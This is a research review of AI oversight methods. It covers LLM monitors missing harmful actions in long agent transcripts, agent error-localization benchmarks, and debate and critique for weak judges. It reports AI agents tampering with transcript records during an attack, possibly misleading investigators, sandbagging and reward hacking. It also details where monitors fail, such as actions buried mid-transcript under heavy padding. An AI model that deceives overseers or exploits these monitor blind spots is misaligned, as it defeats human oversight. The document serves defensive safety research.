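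Naming the behavior seems to have helped here, as it did in Xu's experiment, although the later sweep also covered more transcripts. That sweep still missed some cases, which METR attributes mainly to how complicated the tampering was. Falsified records are a problem for any overseer that relies on transcripts, because it can read a false entry correctly and still accept it as true.

The AI agents that analyzed the transcripts were unreliable in other ways. One overlooked a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about, and one failed to make clear that a code change with an innocuous description was malicious. The investigators couldn't rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol had misled them on purpose, since other copies of it had taken part in the attack. They thought a reasonable human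 researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these errors, but the investigators had only six days on site and too much to read. Better prompts improved the results somewhat, but the investigators still expected that they had missed some errors.

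## Do monitors miss more in longer agent transcripts?

*Classifier Context Rot* (Martin and Roger, May 2026) tested three leading models of the time as monitors: Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All three were more likely to miss a harmful action in a long transcript than the same action in a short one. Earlier tests of monitors rarely used transcripts of more than 100,000 tokens, and many real transcripts are far longer, so Martin and Roger think those tests probably overestimated how well monitors work.

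### Planted actions and padded cases

Martin and Roger, who did the work in Anthropic's fellowship program, built two kinds of test. In the first, they took a clean transcript of an author's sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and planted a harmful action in one of the agent's steps. These cases are obvious in that a monitor can easily see the problem in a short transcript.

The second kind starts from MonitorBench, a set of transcripts made for testing monitors, in which the agent's harmful behavior is subtler. Martin and Roger padded these with clean Claude Code transcripts, either at the front or at both ends. The harmful episode stays the same, so any drop in recall is due to the added text.

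The monitor's prompt resembled one that Anthropic uses to review transcripts after the fact. It listed the categories of harm to flag, such as sabotage, deception and weakening security, and included a question about whether the transcript contained any of them. Further instructions after the transcript were to be suspicious but balanced, and not to flag certain legitimate activities, which the prompt described. The monitors still missed more as transcripts grew, even though the prompt had instructions both before and after the transcript, as is advised for long texts.

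The monitor had to begin its reply with "true" or "false". Martin and Roger adjusted the prompt wording slightly for each model until the model flagged fewer than 2% of clean transcripts. But they did not measure the false positive rates precisely, and they consider comparisons of one model at different transcript lengths more reliable than comparisons between models.

### Misses after 800,000 tokens

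When 800,000 tokens of harmless activity (about 2,000 pages) were added before the MonitorBench cases, the three models missed the harmful action 2 to 30 times as often as in the original transcripts. The obvious planted actions also became much harder to detect in a long transcript, and none of the models caught all of them.

A ratio like this is hard to interpret without the miss rate it starts from, as some hypothetical cases show:

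| Missed in the original transcript | Missed if the rate doubles | Missed if it rises 30-fold |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 2% | 30% |
| 3% | 6% | 90% |
| 20% | 40% | impossible |

A miss rate can't exceed 100%, so the monitor with the largest increase in misses, 30-fold, must have caught at least about 97% of the cases in the original short transcripts. It wasn't necessarily the worst of the three on long transcripts. For example, a monitor whose miss rate rose from 20% to 40% would miss more cases there than one whose rate rose from 1% to 30%.

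The lowest detection rate was 5% of harmful actions, by a model working without extended thinking (written reasoning before the answer) when the MonitorBench case had 500,000 tokens of padding before it and 100,000 after it. Padding also reduced recall for Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking, but by much less.

The reply format probably explains part of that difference. Models without extended thinking had to give their verdict before writing any observations about the transcript, while models with extended thinking could take notes on suspicious steps first.

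### The position of the action

Martin and Roger also moved the planted action to different places in the transcript. Monitors were worst at detecting it in the middle, and the effect was stronger for the model without extended thinking. This fits the U-shaped pattern Liu and colleagues found in 2023 better than Veseli and colleagues' later finding that models read the beginning worst once an input fills most of the context window.

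The padded cases suggest that placing a harmful action near the end of a transcript does little to help monitors detect it unless very little text follows. Detection fell to 5% when the action had 500,000 tokens before it and 100,000 after it, which put it about five-sixths of the way through. An operator who reviews finished transcripts can't control how much ordinary work follows a harmful step, but one who reviews them during the task has some control. One of the remedies that Martin and Roger tried is based on this idea.

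### Remedies that work mainly on obvious cases

More reasoning usually raised recall, but not always. Raising Claude Opus 4.6's thinking budget had no effect because the model didn't use the extra budget. GPT-5.4 did reason more, but it caught no more of the MonitorBench cases with padding in front. An operator therefore can't assume that a higher reasoning setting will make a monitor more reliable on long transcripts.

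Repeated checks helped more consistently. The monitor reads the transcript up to a given action, then rereads it from the start after later actions. More frequent checks raised detection because a harmful action was more likely to be near the end of the text when the monitor read it. However, they don't reduce the amount of text before the action, and 800,000 tokens of earlier text were enough to at least double the misses. Rereading also takes a lot of compute, and each check adds another chance of a false alarm, as does each extra action in a transcript.

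Models could spot the planted actions if the transcript stopped immediately afterwards, and failed only when more text followed. Martin and Roger therefore inserted, after every tool call, a reminder to look for harmful actions. This helped with the obvious planted actions but not with the MonitorBench cases with 300,000 tokens of padding on each side.

They also fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on two kinds of data, with inputs of up to 65,000 tokens. The first was real transcripts with a synthetic one-line attack inserted, much like the planted-action test. The second was made-up business records, such as a log of company spending with a policy on which employees needed approval for which purchases. The model had to find the entries that broke the policy, which exercises the same skill without any harmful code. The table compares the remedies' results on the two tests.

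| Remedy | Obvious planted actions | Subtler cases with padding |
|---|---|---|
| More reasoning | Usually helped | No gain for GPT-5.4 with padding in front |
| Reminder after every tool call | Helped | No help with 300,000 tokens on each side |
| Training on planted attacks | Large gain | No statistically significant gain |
| Training on business records | Small gain at best | Worse |

Adding more varied business records didn't help either. Martin and Roger suspect that training on planted attacks mostly taught the model to notice commands that look out of place, and they consider neither dataset good enough for training a real monitor. But they see the large gain on planted actions as evidence that models can classify long transcripts better than they do now, and they expect better training data could help them do so.

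Given the results in the table, an operator who tested remedies only on planted actions, which are easy to make and score, would have wrongly concluded that reminders or fine-tuning had largely fixed the problem. The subtler cases require the monitor to judge whether an action was acceptable in its setting, and a reminder to look harder doesn't supply that judgment.

### Retrieval scores beside monitor recall

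If unreliable reading causes these misses, models that are better at long-context retrieval should miss less. On MRCR, a test in which a model must reproduce one of eight similar pieces of writing, Claude Opus 4.6 scores 76.0% at lengths up to a million tokens, GPT-5.4 scores 36.6% and Gemini 3.1 Pro scores 26.3%. (The news site Aigazine gives 78.3% for Opus 4.6, a difference too small to matter here.) As monitors, all three missed at least twice as many of the MonitorBench cases after 800,000 tokens of padding, so even a score in the high seventies was not enough to keep a monitor's recall from falling.

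If the three models ranked in the same order on both measures, that would be only weak evidence that the measures are related. Three models can be ranked in six ways, so two unrelated measures would give the same ranking one time in six. The models also differ in many ways besides retrieval, including how their developers trained them to respond to signs of harm.

Calibration is a more serious problem. "Below 2%" could mean 1.9% for one model and 0.1% for another, and the model that flags more readily will catch more harmful actions without reading any better. Suppose a monitor gives each transcript a suspicion score and flags those above some threshold. Harmless transcripts score 0 on average and harmful ones 3, and both kinds vary around their average in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Here is what happens to the same monitor at two different thresholds:

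| False positive rate | Recall | Missed |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1.9% | 82% | 18% |
| 0.1% | 46% | 54% |

Both false-alarm rates satisfy the limit of 2%, but the stricter monitor misses three times as many harmful actions. Telling the two rates apart takes many clean transcripts. An experimenter who sees no false alarms in 150 of them can say with 95% confidence only that the true rate is below about 2%. Martin and Roger's monitors also gave yes-or-no answers instead of scores, so their false-alarm rates could not be matched afterwards by adjusting a threshold.

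A better test would compare successive models from the same developer that have very different retrieval scores. For MRCR at 512,000 to one million tokens, the software vendor CodingFleet lists scores of 36.6% for GPT-5.4 and 74.0% for GPT-5.5. It lists 32.2% for Claude Opus 4.7, less than half the score of Opus 4.6. If recall on padded transcripts rose from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 and fell from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7, at matched false positive rates, that would be much stronger evidence than a ranking of three unrelated models.

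Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the test on a model with near-perfect retrieval, such as GPT-6 Astra, which scores 96.3% on MRCR at the longest lengths. This is the most important gap in the evidence, because all the models Martin and Roger used as monitors were weak or middling at retrieval by late 2026 standards. A reasonable guess is that newer models would catch most of the obvious planted actions, since finding those is most like retrieval. It is much less certain that they would catch the subtler ones.

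A small experiment with an older model, GPT-4.1 mini, suggests that monitors can miss more when they read long transcripts whole. The model read agent transcripts of up to 150,000 tokens, some of which showed an agent deliberately underperforming. It missed many of these cases but caught them when it read the same transcripts a few messages at a time. In OpenAI's tests, the same model found a single planted fact at any position in a million tokens, so a perfect score on the easiest retrieval test did not prevent misses in much shorter transcripts. The model also missed all 70 cases in two other categories, whichever way it read them, so length wasn't the main obstacle there.

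Those transcripts came from MALT, a dataset of agent behavior collected by METR. METR (2025) says that the dataset contains few natural examples of worrying behavior, that the prompted examples are often obvious, and that transcripts may not reveal some kinds of underperformance. Some of the 70 misses might therefore have happened because the transcripts lacked evidence, although people had reviewed the cases.

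Short tests are an even worse basis for choosing a monitor than a retrieval score at the right length. *Long Context Benchmarks* cites an earlier evaluation, Michelangelo, in which GPT and Claude models beat Gemini models on inputs under 8,000 tokens but declined faster as inputs grew, so Gemini could overtake them at a million tokens. Similarly, in Xu's length test in *The Oversight Gap*, two monitors were nearly perfect on short sessions but close to guessing on long ones.

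### How far the padded transcripts resemble real ones

Joining unrelated transcripts produces an unrealistic record, because the user, project and files may all change abruptly between sessions. A monitor might examine the transcript more closely at the join, which would make the test too easy, or it might treat the last session as a separate matter, which could make the test easier or harder. The planted-action test has less of this problem because the harmful step sits inside a real session, and recall fell in that test too.

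Real sessions could also be harder than joined ones. In a joined session, everything the monitor needs to judge the action is in the original MonitorBench transcript, and the padding is irrelevant. In a real session of the same length, the decisive instruction might be hundreds of thousands of tokens before the action, like the user's warning about the "old_results" directory. But a long real session also contains evidence of what the user normally wants, which could help the monitor recognize an action that doesn't fit.

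Another objection is that the padding may change what looks normal to the monitor. After reading hundreds of thousands of tokens of harmless commands, a model may be less inclined to find the next one suspicious, even if it reads that command perfectly. For the hypothetical monitor above, a threshold shift that cut false alarms from 1.9% to 0.1% would triple the misses, which is within the range that Martin and Roger found. They didn't measure false positive rates precisely, so they can't rule out that such a shift explains some of the decline.

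Earlier harmless text probably isn't the only reason monitors miss planted actions. If it gradually made monitors less likely to catch them, detection should be worst at the very end of the transcript, after the most harmless text, but it was worst in the middle. The monitors also recognized planted actions when the transcript stopped right after them, with all the earlier harmless text still in place, so the text that follows an action must cause some of the misses.

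The shift could also go the other way. *Paranoid Monitors* (Yang, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) found that in contexts beyond 30,000 tokens, standard monitors gave harmless transcripts higher suspicion scores than malicious ones. That test used a different task and lengthened its transcripts artificially too. Both results suggest that monitors become less reliable, but they call for different responses. A monitor that has only become too cautious about flagging can recover its recall with a lower threshold, but no threshold can fix one that ranks harmless transcripts above malicious ones.

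Some of the decline could also come from instability. Putting meaningless strings of made-up words in front of a question can change a model's answer on a small share of questions, for better or worse. If a monitor already catches nearly everything, almost any change is for the worse. A little instability would therefore look like a loss of recall, but it would not bring detection down to 5%.

The planted actions covered only two kinds of harmful behavior, and the MonitorBench cases that Martin and Roger describe involve a third. The clean transcripts came from one person's work with one agent. The "2 to 30 times" figure therefore may not hold for every monitor, and an operator whose agents do legal research or manage a database might see a larger or smaller decline.

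Martin and Roger tested only harmful episodes that take up a short stretch of the transcript. They note that an episode spread over the whole transcript could be harder to catch. Padding can't easily test this, because spreading out an episode changes the episode as well as the length. This limitation probably makes the results too optimistic about long transcripts, whereas the change in what looks normal may make them too pessimistic about how well models read.

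### Finding mistakes in real agent traces

Benchmarks built from agents' natural mistakes avoid the problems of joining and planting. The best known is TRAIL, which *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026) describes as 148 traces (transcripts divided into recorded steps) with 841 marked errors. The errors include poor plans, misuse of tools and failures to follow instructions. Some traces come from agents looking up information and others from agents fixing software, and the software traces are much longer. These benchmarks usually require monitors to identify where an error occurred, which is harder than giving a yes-or-no verdict.

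*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) compared a GPT-4o judge on 143 TRAIL traces with a baseline that names a step in the middle without reading anything. The baseline finds the right step in 10% of the information traces and 3% of the software traces. The judge, which saw each step's name, status and attributes, never named exactly the right step. It came within two steps on 18% of the traces, which is hardly better than the roughly 16% expected from random guessing, given that the traces average about 32 steps. The comparison shows that a score that counts near misses can mean little. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and current models would probably do better.

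A newer method does much better than chance, and its results suggest that length makes the critical step harder to find. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) has a model look for possible triggers of a failure, back each with evidence from the trace, and classify the state of each error before naming the critical step. It finds the right step 52.75% of the time on τ²-Bench, a set of customer-service tasks. On SWE-Bench Pro, whose programming traces average about 120 steps, it succeeds 24.41% of the time, compared with about 17% for a baseline that asks a model directly. Without the classification stage, accuracy falls by about an eighth on τ²-Bench and by a third on SWE-Bench Pro, so this stage seems to help more when there is more to search.

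The drop from 53% to 24% is only weak evidence that longer traces make models read worse. A random guess among 120 steps would be right less than 1% of the time, so 24% is about 29 times better than chance. *From Anomalies to Failures* (2026) reports a median of only 14 events for traces from the same customer-service benchmark. If the method's traces were about that long, a random guess would be right 7% of the time, and 53% would be only about seven times better than chance. Programming mistakes also differ from customer-service mistakes. Separating these explanations requires lengthening the same trace, as Martin and Roger did.

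Natural errors also show better than planted ones what a monitor has to notice. *From Anomalies to Failures* classifies 391 errors by cause. Planning accounts for 19.7%, combining evidence for 18.4%, carrying out a step for 16.9%, and the agent's assessment of its own work for 15.6%. Single bad commands, which planted actions imitate, are therefore probably a minority of errors. A monitor can often recognize a bad plan or an unjustified claim of success only by reading other parts of the trace. Web-research traces in the collection contain 6.2 errors each on average, so finding an error in one is much easier than finding the error that mattered.

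The traces in that collection have up to 250 events, and none of these benchmarks includes a controlled test comparable to Martin and Roger's, which used 800,000 tokens of padding. Ordinary mistakes also differ from deliberate harm because they usually leave signs in later steps, such as failing tests, while a harmful action can succeed without affecting anything else in the record.

Another common weakness is that a benchmark may include only failed runs, so it doesn't test whether a judge can tell if a trace contains an error. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports balanced accuracy for this reason. It also counts an error as located only if the monitor both flags the trace and names the right step, so a monitor gets no credit for flagging the trace over something else.

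Traverse, a benchmark introduced in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), comes closest to what a test of long-transcript monitoring needs. It contains long runs with naturally occurring mistakes, along with runs that have no mistakes. People verified where the first mistake occurred in each faulty run, and these positions vary enough that always guessing the same one fails. Researchers could add harmless activity to both faulty and clean runs to measure recall and false alarms at every length. This would also show whether models with near-perfect MRCR scores still lose track of naturally occurring mistakes.

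## Do more rounds of debate or critique help the judge?

More rounds usually don't help the judge much. In most experiments, the judge gained a good deal from hearing an opponent or critic once, but little or nothing from hearing the two sides continue. Some weak judges got worse with more rounds. The transcript grows with each round, but most of these debates were only a few pages long, so poor reading of long inputs is unlikely to be the main reason extra rounds don't help more.

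### Debates about stories the judge couldn't read

The results that shaped expectations come from the 2024 experiment by Khan and colleagues, in which two debaters who had read a science-fiction story argued before a judge who hadn't. Hiding the story forces the judge to rely on the debaters, much as a person might have to rely on a system that knows more. It also shows how much the debate contributes, because the judge can do little better than guess without it:

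| Help the judge received | Model judge | Human judges |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate, three rounds | 76% | 88% |

A model that read the story for itself scored 92.5%.

Khan and colleagues then varied the number of rounds in a debate, up to six. Model judges did best after one or two rounds. GPT-4-Turbo stayed accurate as the rounds went on, but weaker judges such as GPT-3.5-Turbo got significantly worse after the second round. The main experiments still used three rounds, because a debater needs that many to make a case, criticize the other side's case and answer criticism of its own. In consultancy, more rounds raised accuracy. Khan and colleagues suspect that asking more questions made the judge less inclined to go along with the consultant.

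Combining several verdicts on a debate helped more than extending the debate. Taking the majority of three verdicts on the same debate raised GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy by 4 points. Pooling the verdicts of up to six people, weighted by their confidence, raised human accuracy from 88% to between 95% and 98%.

People can also stop a debate too soon. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) also hid the story, but they used skilled human debaters and let human judges decide when to end the debate. Each extra round lowered the judge's score slightly, by about as much as lowering their probability for the right answer from 83% to 80%. Judges stopped after 2.7 rounds on average and were right 84% of the time, compared with 4 rounds and 74% for consultancy. Judges got about 24 of the 154 debates wrong. In a quarter of those, the judge had stopped after one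 round, before either debater could answer the other, and in another 8% the judge stopped immediately after changing sides.

### Judges who can see the whole problem

Debaters who can read a story hidden from the judge can help by revealing what it says, but if the judge can already see everything, a debate can help only by improving the judge's reasoning. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested both situations on nine sets of questions, with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the debaters and four models as judges. Some questions came with an article that only the debaters could read. Others, on subjects such as mathematics and logic, had no article, so the judge and debaters had the same information.

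Cutting the debates from three rounds to one had no significant effect on accuracy. When judges had the same information as the debaters, debate helped only slightly or not at all compared with letting the judge answer alone, and the weakest judge, Gemma 7B, did better alone.

Kenton and colleagues also gave the judges the article directly, without a debate. All four judges, including Gemma 7B, then scored higher than with any other method. A debate is therefore a poor substitute for the text itself when the judge can read it well. Debate should become more useful when the text is too long for the judge, but these experiments didn't include a text that long.

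### Five pairings of debaters and judges

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, May 2026) is the most detailed test of extra rounds. A strong model, the proposer, solves a problem. A critic then says whether it agrees with the answer and why, and the two exchange rebuttals before a weaker model judges whether the answer is right. Neither debater has to defend a position it disagrees with. The paper compares this setup with consultancy, in which the proposer defends its answer without a critic.

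The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the model must find the rule that turns one grid of colors into another. Software could check every answer, and the judge could see the problem and the answer. The table shows the gain from debate over consultancy in points of macro-F1, which weighs errors on right and wrong answers equally. It also compares the full debate with a version that ended after the critic's opening statement.

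| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from debate | Same verdict without rebuttals | Change in error rate from rebuttals |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 96.3% | +0.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 99.2% | −0.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 94.1% | −0.8 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 93.6% | −1.1 |
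| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 86.6% | −0.2 |

Debate helped three of the five pairings, and removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference to any of those three. The critic's opening statement accounted for the whole gain. For the Gemini pairing, a full debate also cost more, at about 49 cents per puzzle compared with about 13 cents for one critique and a verdict. Neither figure includes the cost of producing the answer.

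The rebuttals did change the verdicts of the smallest judge, Qwen3-4B, moving 104 from rejecting the answer to accepting it and only 28 the other way. It accepted more right answers and more wrong ones, so its error rate barely changed. The proposer seems to have persuaded the judge without helping it tell right answers from wrong ones.

The experiment had one exchange of openings and at most two rounds of rebuttals, so it can't show what ten rounds would do. The 14-point gain for the larger Qwen pairing also shrank to 7.3 points with a simpler judge prompt, mainly because the judge then did better with consultancy.

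### What the critic and the judge each need

Elasky and colleagues argue that a critic can help only if it is better at telling right answers from wrong ones than the judge is alone, and if the judge checks what the critic says instead of repeating it. The three pairings that gained met both conditions, and the two that didn't gain met neither.

In one programming task, for example, the program had to construct a tree with a given number of nodes and a given total for the sizes of its branches. The proposer's program accepted some totals that no tree can have. Without a critic, the judge ran the sample cases from the problem, which all worked, and approved the program. When a critic pointed out that the smallest possible total was higher than the program assumed, the judge made up a new test case, traced the program through it and saw it fail.

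The gpt-oss judge did the opposite on another task. The critic correctly warned that the program failed when the input was zero. The judge responded with a table that listed zero as a special case in the program, although the code contained no such case. It then approved the program with 99% confidence. Another round of critique would not have helped, because the judge had already received a correct warning and misread it.

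Elasky and colleagues had Claude Opus label samples of correct verdicts by whether the judge had done its own checking. The three judges that gained from debate checked at least 91% of the time when a critic was present. The gpt-oss judge checked 82% of the time in consultancy but only 31% in debate, as if it were relying on the critic to check for it. Nobody has compared Opus's labels with human ones, but a drop of 51 percentage points is probably too large to be an artifact of the labelling.

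Using a stronger model as the judge can provide much of the benefit of adding a critic. When the larger Qwen3.5-122B replaced Qwen3.5-35B as judge, debate's advantage over consultancy fell from 14.0 points to 3.3. The judge's score with debate hardly changed, but its score with consultancy rose by 11 points.

These conclusions rest on only five pairings. The models that met both conditions were also the most capable, so general ability may explain part of the difference.

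### More rounds during training

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* provides the clearest result in favor of longer exchanges. It trains models on the judge's verdicts after exchanges of one, two or three turns. With a deliberately weakened judge, each added turn kept the verdicts reliable for longer, and the trained model became more accurate. With three turns, the weakened judge nearly matched the accuracy of a normal judge with two.

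This seems to contradict the results for Qwen3-4B and gpt-oss-20B, two weak judges that gained nothing from rebuttals. The difference may be that training selects for arguments that fool the judge. If a model learns to write misleading critiques, replies to those critiques become valuable, even though a reply would add little to a critique from a model that hadn't learned to mislead. Elasky and colleagues tested only models that were already trained and say that their results don't apply to training.

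An operator could therefore use short exchanges to review work and longer ones to train the reviewers. The comparison stops at three turns, so it is still unclear how many are enough in training.

### Groups of models that argue among themselves

In another kind of debate, several models answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own. There is no separate judge, and software takes the majority answer. Here too, most of the benefit comes early. In a trial on 50 difficult science questions, *When Order Matters* (2026) found that groups of three models made most of their gains by the fourth round, when their agreement also stopped rising. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* cites one earlier study in which rounds beyond the fourth added nothing, and another in which more rounds lowered performance.

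*Efficient LLM Safety Evaluation through Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) reports results for each added round of debate. Models debate whether an AI system's reply is harmful, and the score is Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement with the benchmark's labels beyond what would be expected by chance.

| Rounds | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Kappa | 0.571 | 0.696 | 0.714 | 0.733 | 0.726 | 0.722 |

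The first round provides more than three quarters of the total gain. The paper attributes the later decline to noise and accumulated errors, but the drop is only 0.011, which could be chance.

In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), accuracy rose by as much as 32 points between the first and last rounds when the tiny Qwen3-1.7B judged answers together with a much stronger model. Pairs of strong models gained at most 5 points. Some of the larger gain may have come from the small model learning the required format from its partner. When the software couldn't read a verdict, it recorded "A" in the first round and kept the previous verdict in later rounds, and it didn't save the original replies. The paper does not attribute the gain to the debate.

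### Is the length of the transcript to blame?

A six-round debate under Khan and colleagues' limit of 150 words per argument has at most 1,800 words, or perhaps 2,200 to 3,000 tokens. Any current model can read that easily, but GPT-3.5-Turbo may not have been able to. In Liu and colleagues' test with Wikipedia passages, its accuracy fell by about 20 points when the answer moved from the start to the middle of prompts of roughly 2,900 tokens. Trouble reading the longer transcripts could therefore explain part of GPT-3.5-Turbo's decline, which was the largest of any judge's, but it wouldn't be a reason to expect the same decline from newer models.

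Repetition is another likely cause. When Michael and colleagues used GPT-4 as the debaters, 35% of the material they quoted had already appeared in the debate, compared with 3% for human debaters. The GPT-4 debates ran for 3.8 rounds on average, and the judges' confidence in the right answer hardly rose. Khan and colleagues also found debaters repeating old quotes when the story contained better ones. In 67% of the debates that human judges got wrong, the debater arguing for the right answer used evidence poorly.

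A third possibility, suggested by Khan and colleagues, is that more rounds didn't help because the debater on the wrong side became more persuasive as the debate went on. In their tests, judges who saw only verified quotes did better than judges who saw both quotes and arguments, so the debaters' own words seem to help the wrong side. If later rounds add arguments but few new quotes, they favour the wrong side. But when they had GPT-4-Turbo rate possible arguments for each round, its ratings fell over time for the wrong side and rose for the right side. The explanation and this result could both be correct if persistence persuades weak judges but not strong ones.

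To isolate the effect of length, an experimenter could compare a three-round debate, the same debate padded with irrelevant text, and a six-round debate as long as the padded one. If the judge did as badly with the padded debate as with the six-round one, length would be the cause. None of these studies made that comparison. Elasky and colleagues say they didn't examine whether the length of the question or answer affected which verdicts changed.

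### Many turns and many tokens

Some debates between people have many short speeches and others have a few long ones, so the effects of turns and tokens can be studied separately. For *Debatrix*, Liang, Ye and colleagues (2024) collected 100 written debates from a website where users vote on the winner. The debates ranged from 4 to 10 speeches and averaged about 4,300 tokens. GPT-4 judged the longer debates well but did worse on those with many speeches. Keeping track of who had answered what seems to have been harder for it than reading more text. Debates with more speeches may also be harder to judge for other reasons, such as the sides being more evenly matched.

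The remedy was to have the model read one speech at a time and take notes. It read each new speech together with its earlier notes, then chose a winner from the notes at the end. It also assessed arguments, sources and language separately. With both changes, the cheaper ChatGPT model predicted the voters' choices better than GPT-4 did when it read each debate whole.

A repeat of the test used 22 debates from university championships, which averaged about 15,000 tokens and had eight speeches by four teams. ChatGPT with notes named a winning team 52% of the time and GPT-4 35%. Picking a team at random would succeed 43% of the time, because most of the debates had two winning teams. A judge that always named the team in one particular position would have scored 73%, because that position happened to win 16 of the 22 debates. The notes may have helped, but the sample is too small to say how much.

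In *DebateBench*, Tiwari, Seth and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, o1 and Claude Haiku 3.5 score each speech and rank the teams in 32 championship debates of the same kind. The inputs averaged 32,000 tokens, and they concluded that models can't handle detailed reasoning over inputs of that size. The evidence for this is weak because the judging manual takes up more than 18,000 of those tokens and they didn't test shorter debates. The models may just be bad at scoring speeches.

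About 70% of the models' scores fell within 5 points of the official score. But official scores vary little, with an average of 80.25 and a standard deviation of 2.69. If they follow a bell curve, giving every speech the average score would come within 5 points about 94% of the time. The models therefore probably did worse than a constant guess, which a longer context window won't fix. All three models are also now well out of date.

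### The advantage of speaking last

GPT-4 judged each of the 22 championship debates three times and chose the team that spoke last in 56 of the 66 trials, although that team had won only 6 of the debates. Liang and colleagues suggest that the last team looks stronger because it can attack everyone else's case and nobody can answer. A general tendency to favor text near the end of the input would have the same effect.

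Short debates show less of this. Kenton and colleagues compared debates in which both sides wrote at the same time with debates in which one side always replied to the other. Giving one side the last word made no significant difference to accuracy. *When Order Matters* examines the opposite bias, in which the model that speaks first has too much influence on the rest of the group, so the direction of the bias depends on the format.

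If the debaters write simultaneously, an operator can control for argument order by judging the debate twice and swapping the order the second time, as Khan and colleagues did. Kenton and colleagues got almost the same average accuracy with half as many judgments by putting the answers in random order and judging once. Neither method works well when each speech answers the one before, because reordering the speeches would make the debate incomprehensible.

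### Critiques of critiques

In a critique chain, the judge can easily miss what the critic missed, and Elasky and colleagues' counts show how often that happens. Their critics are listed in the table as overseers. Recall is the share of wrong answers that the critic objected to.

| Critic | Task | Recall | Correct answers it objected to |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Puzzles | 78% | 1% |
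| Qwen3.5-122B | Code | 73% | 5% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 63% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Puzzles | 49% | 3% |
| gpt-oss-120B | Code | 47% | 4% |

In the three pairings where debate helped, the judge's score ended up within 3 points of the critic's, so the judge adopted the critic's errors along with its insights. Even the best critic here missed more than a fifth of the wrong answers. When a critic missed one, a longer argument was unlikely to help because both sides already agreed.

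The right-hand column is the reason for adding another step, a reply from the author. According to Elasky and colleagues, Saunders and colleagues (2022) and McAleese and colleagues (2024) had found that models' critiques help people find flaws in summaries and code, but critics also invent problems. Invented problems were rare on the puzzles, where the critic would have to make a false rule fit several worked examples. They were more common in code, where a critic can trace a program incorrectly and the mistake looks plausible to anyone who doesn't run the program. The author's reply gives the judge a chance to notice the mistake.

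Saunders and colleagues also found that larger models write better critiques but produce work that is harder to criticize, so critics may not catch a larger share of errors as models improve. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, debaters who revised their arguments after criticism were less persuasive than debaters who wrote several versions and submitted the best.

### How errors build up along a chain

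Suppose the judge has to follow a chain of 20 critiques and replies, each of which depends on the one before. If it reads each link correctly 98% of the time, and the errors are independent, it reads the whole chain correctly

$$0.98^{20} \approx 0.67$$

or 67% of the time. At 99% per link the figure is 82%. To get the whole chain right 95% of the time, the judge would need to read each link correctly 99.7% of the time. A small improvement in reading therefore matters much more for a long chain than for a single critique.

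In practice, a judge's errors are unlikely to be independent. If it misreads the same few difficult cases at every link, its errors will be concentrated in the same chains, and it may read nearly 98% of chains correctly.

The calculation also assumes that an error, once made, stays. A later critique may correct it by quoting the original text again or offering a test that the judge can run. Let $e$ be the chance that a link turns a correct understanding into a wrong one, and $r$ the chance that a link repairs a wrong one. A judge that starts out correct is still correct after $n$ links with probability

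$$\frac{r}{r+e} + \frac{e}{r+e}(1-r-e)^n.$$

With $e$ at 2%, this gives:

| Chance that a link repairs an error | Correct after 20 links | Correct after 100 links |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 67% | 13% |
| 2% | 72% | 51% |
| 10% | 85% | 83% |
| 50% | 96% | 96% |

Accuracy keeps falling as the chain grows if there is no repair, but with repair it settles at $r/(r+e)$. This may also be why extra rounds help some judges and hurt others. If each round spoils 5% of correct verdicts ($e$) and repairs 20% of wrong ones ($r$), accuracy moves towards 80%. After four rounds, a judge that started at 60% would reach 74%, while one that started at 90% would fall to 83%.

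A critic may repeat a mistake even after the proposer corrects it. In one of Elasky and colleagues' puzzles, the critic misread a 6 in the proposer's grid as a 7 and called the answer illegal. The proposer quoted the row again, correctly, but the critic repeated the accusation without rereading the row. On a programming task, another critic left out a step when tracing the code, and repeated the faulty trace after the proposer pointed this out. Both critics were defending a position they had already taken, which may make a model less likely than a new reader to notice its mistake.

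Several short chains that each start from the original work may therefore be safer than one long chain. Under the same assumptions, a judge reads a two-link chain correctly 96% of the time even without repair, and an error in one chain doesn't spread to the others. But the added texts should be criticisms. When Elasky and colleagues gave the judge two independent proposers who each defended their own answer, the larger Qwen judge did no better than with one proposer, and the smaller judge did worse.

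## What is gained and lost by summarizing or dividing transcripts?

If monitors miss more in long transcripts, an operator can try giving them something shorter to read. A model can summarize each part of the transcript and then summarize the summaries. Separate monitors can each read one section. One model can extract the relevant facts and another can judge them. Or a monitor can search the transcript in a file and open only the parts it selects. All four methods make the reading easier, but any of them can hide a passage that would have changed the verdict.

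Suppose a transcript has 800,000 tokens and 400 evenly spaced actions, and in one of them the agent deletes the directory "old_results". The user warned about that directory early in the transcript, 400,000 tokens before the deletion.

### Summaries of summaries

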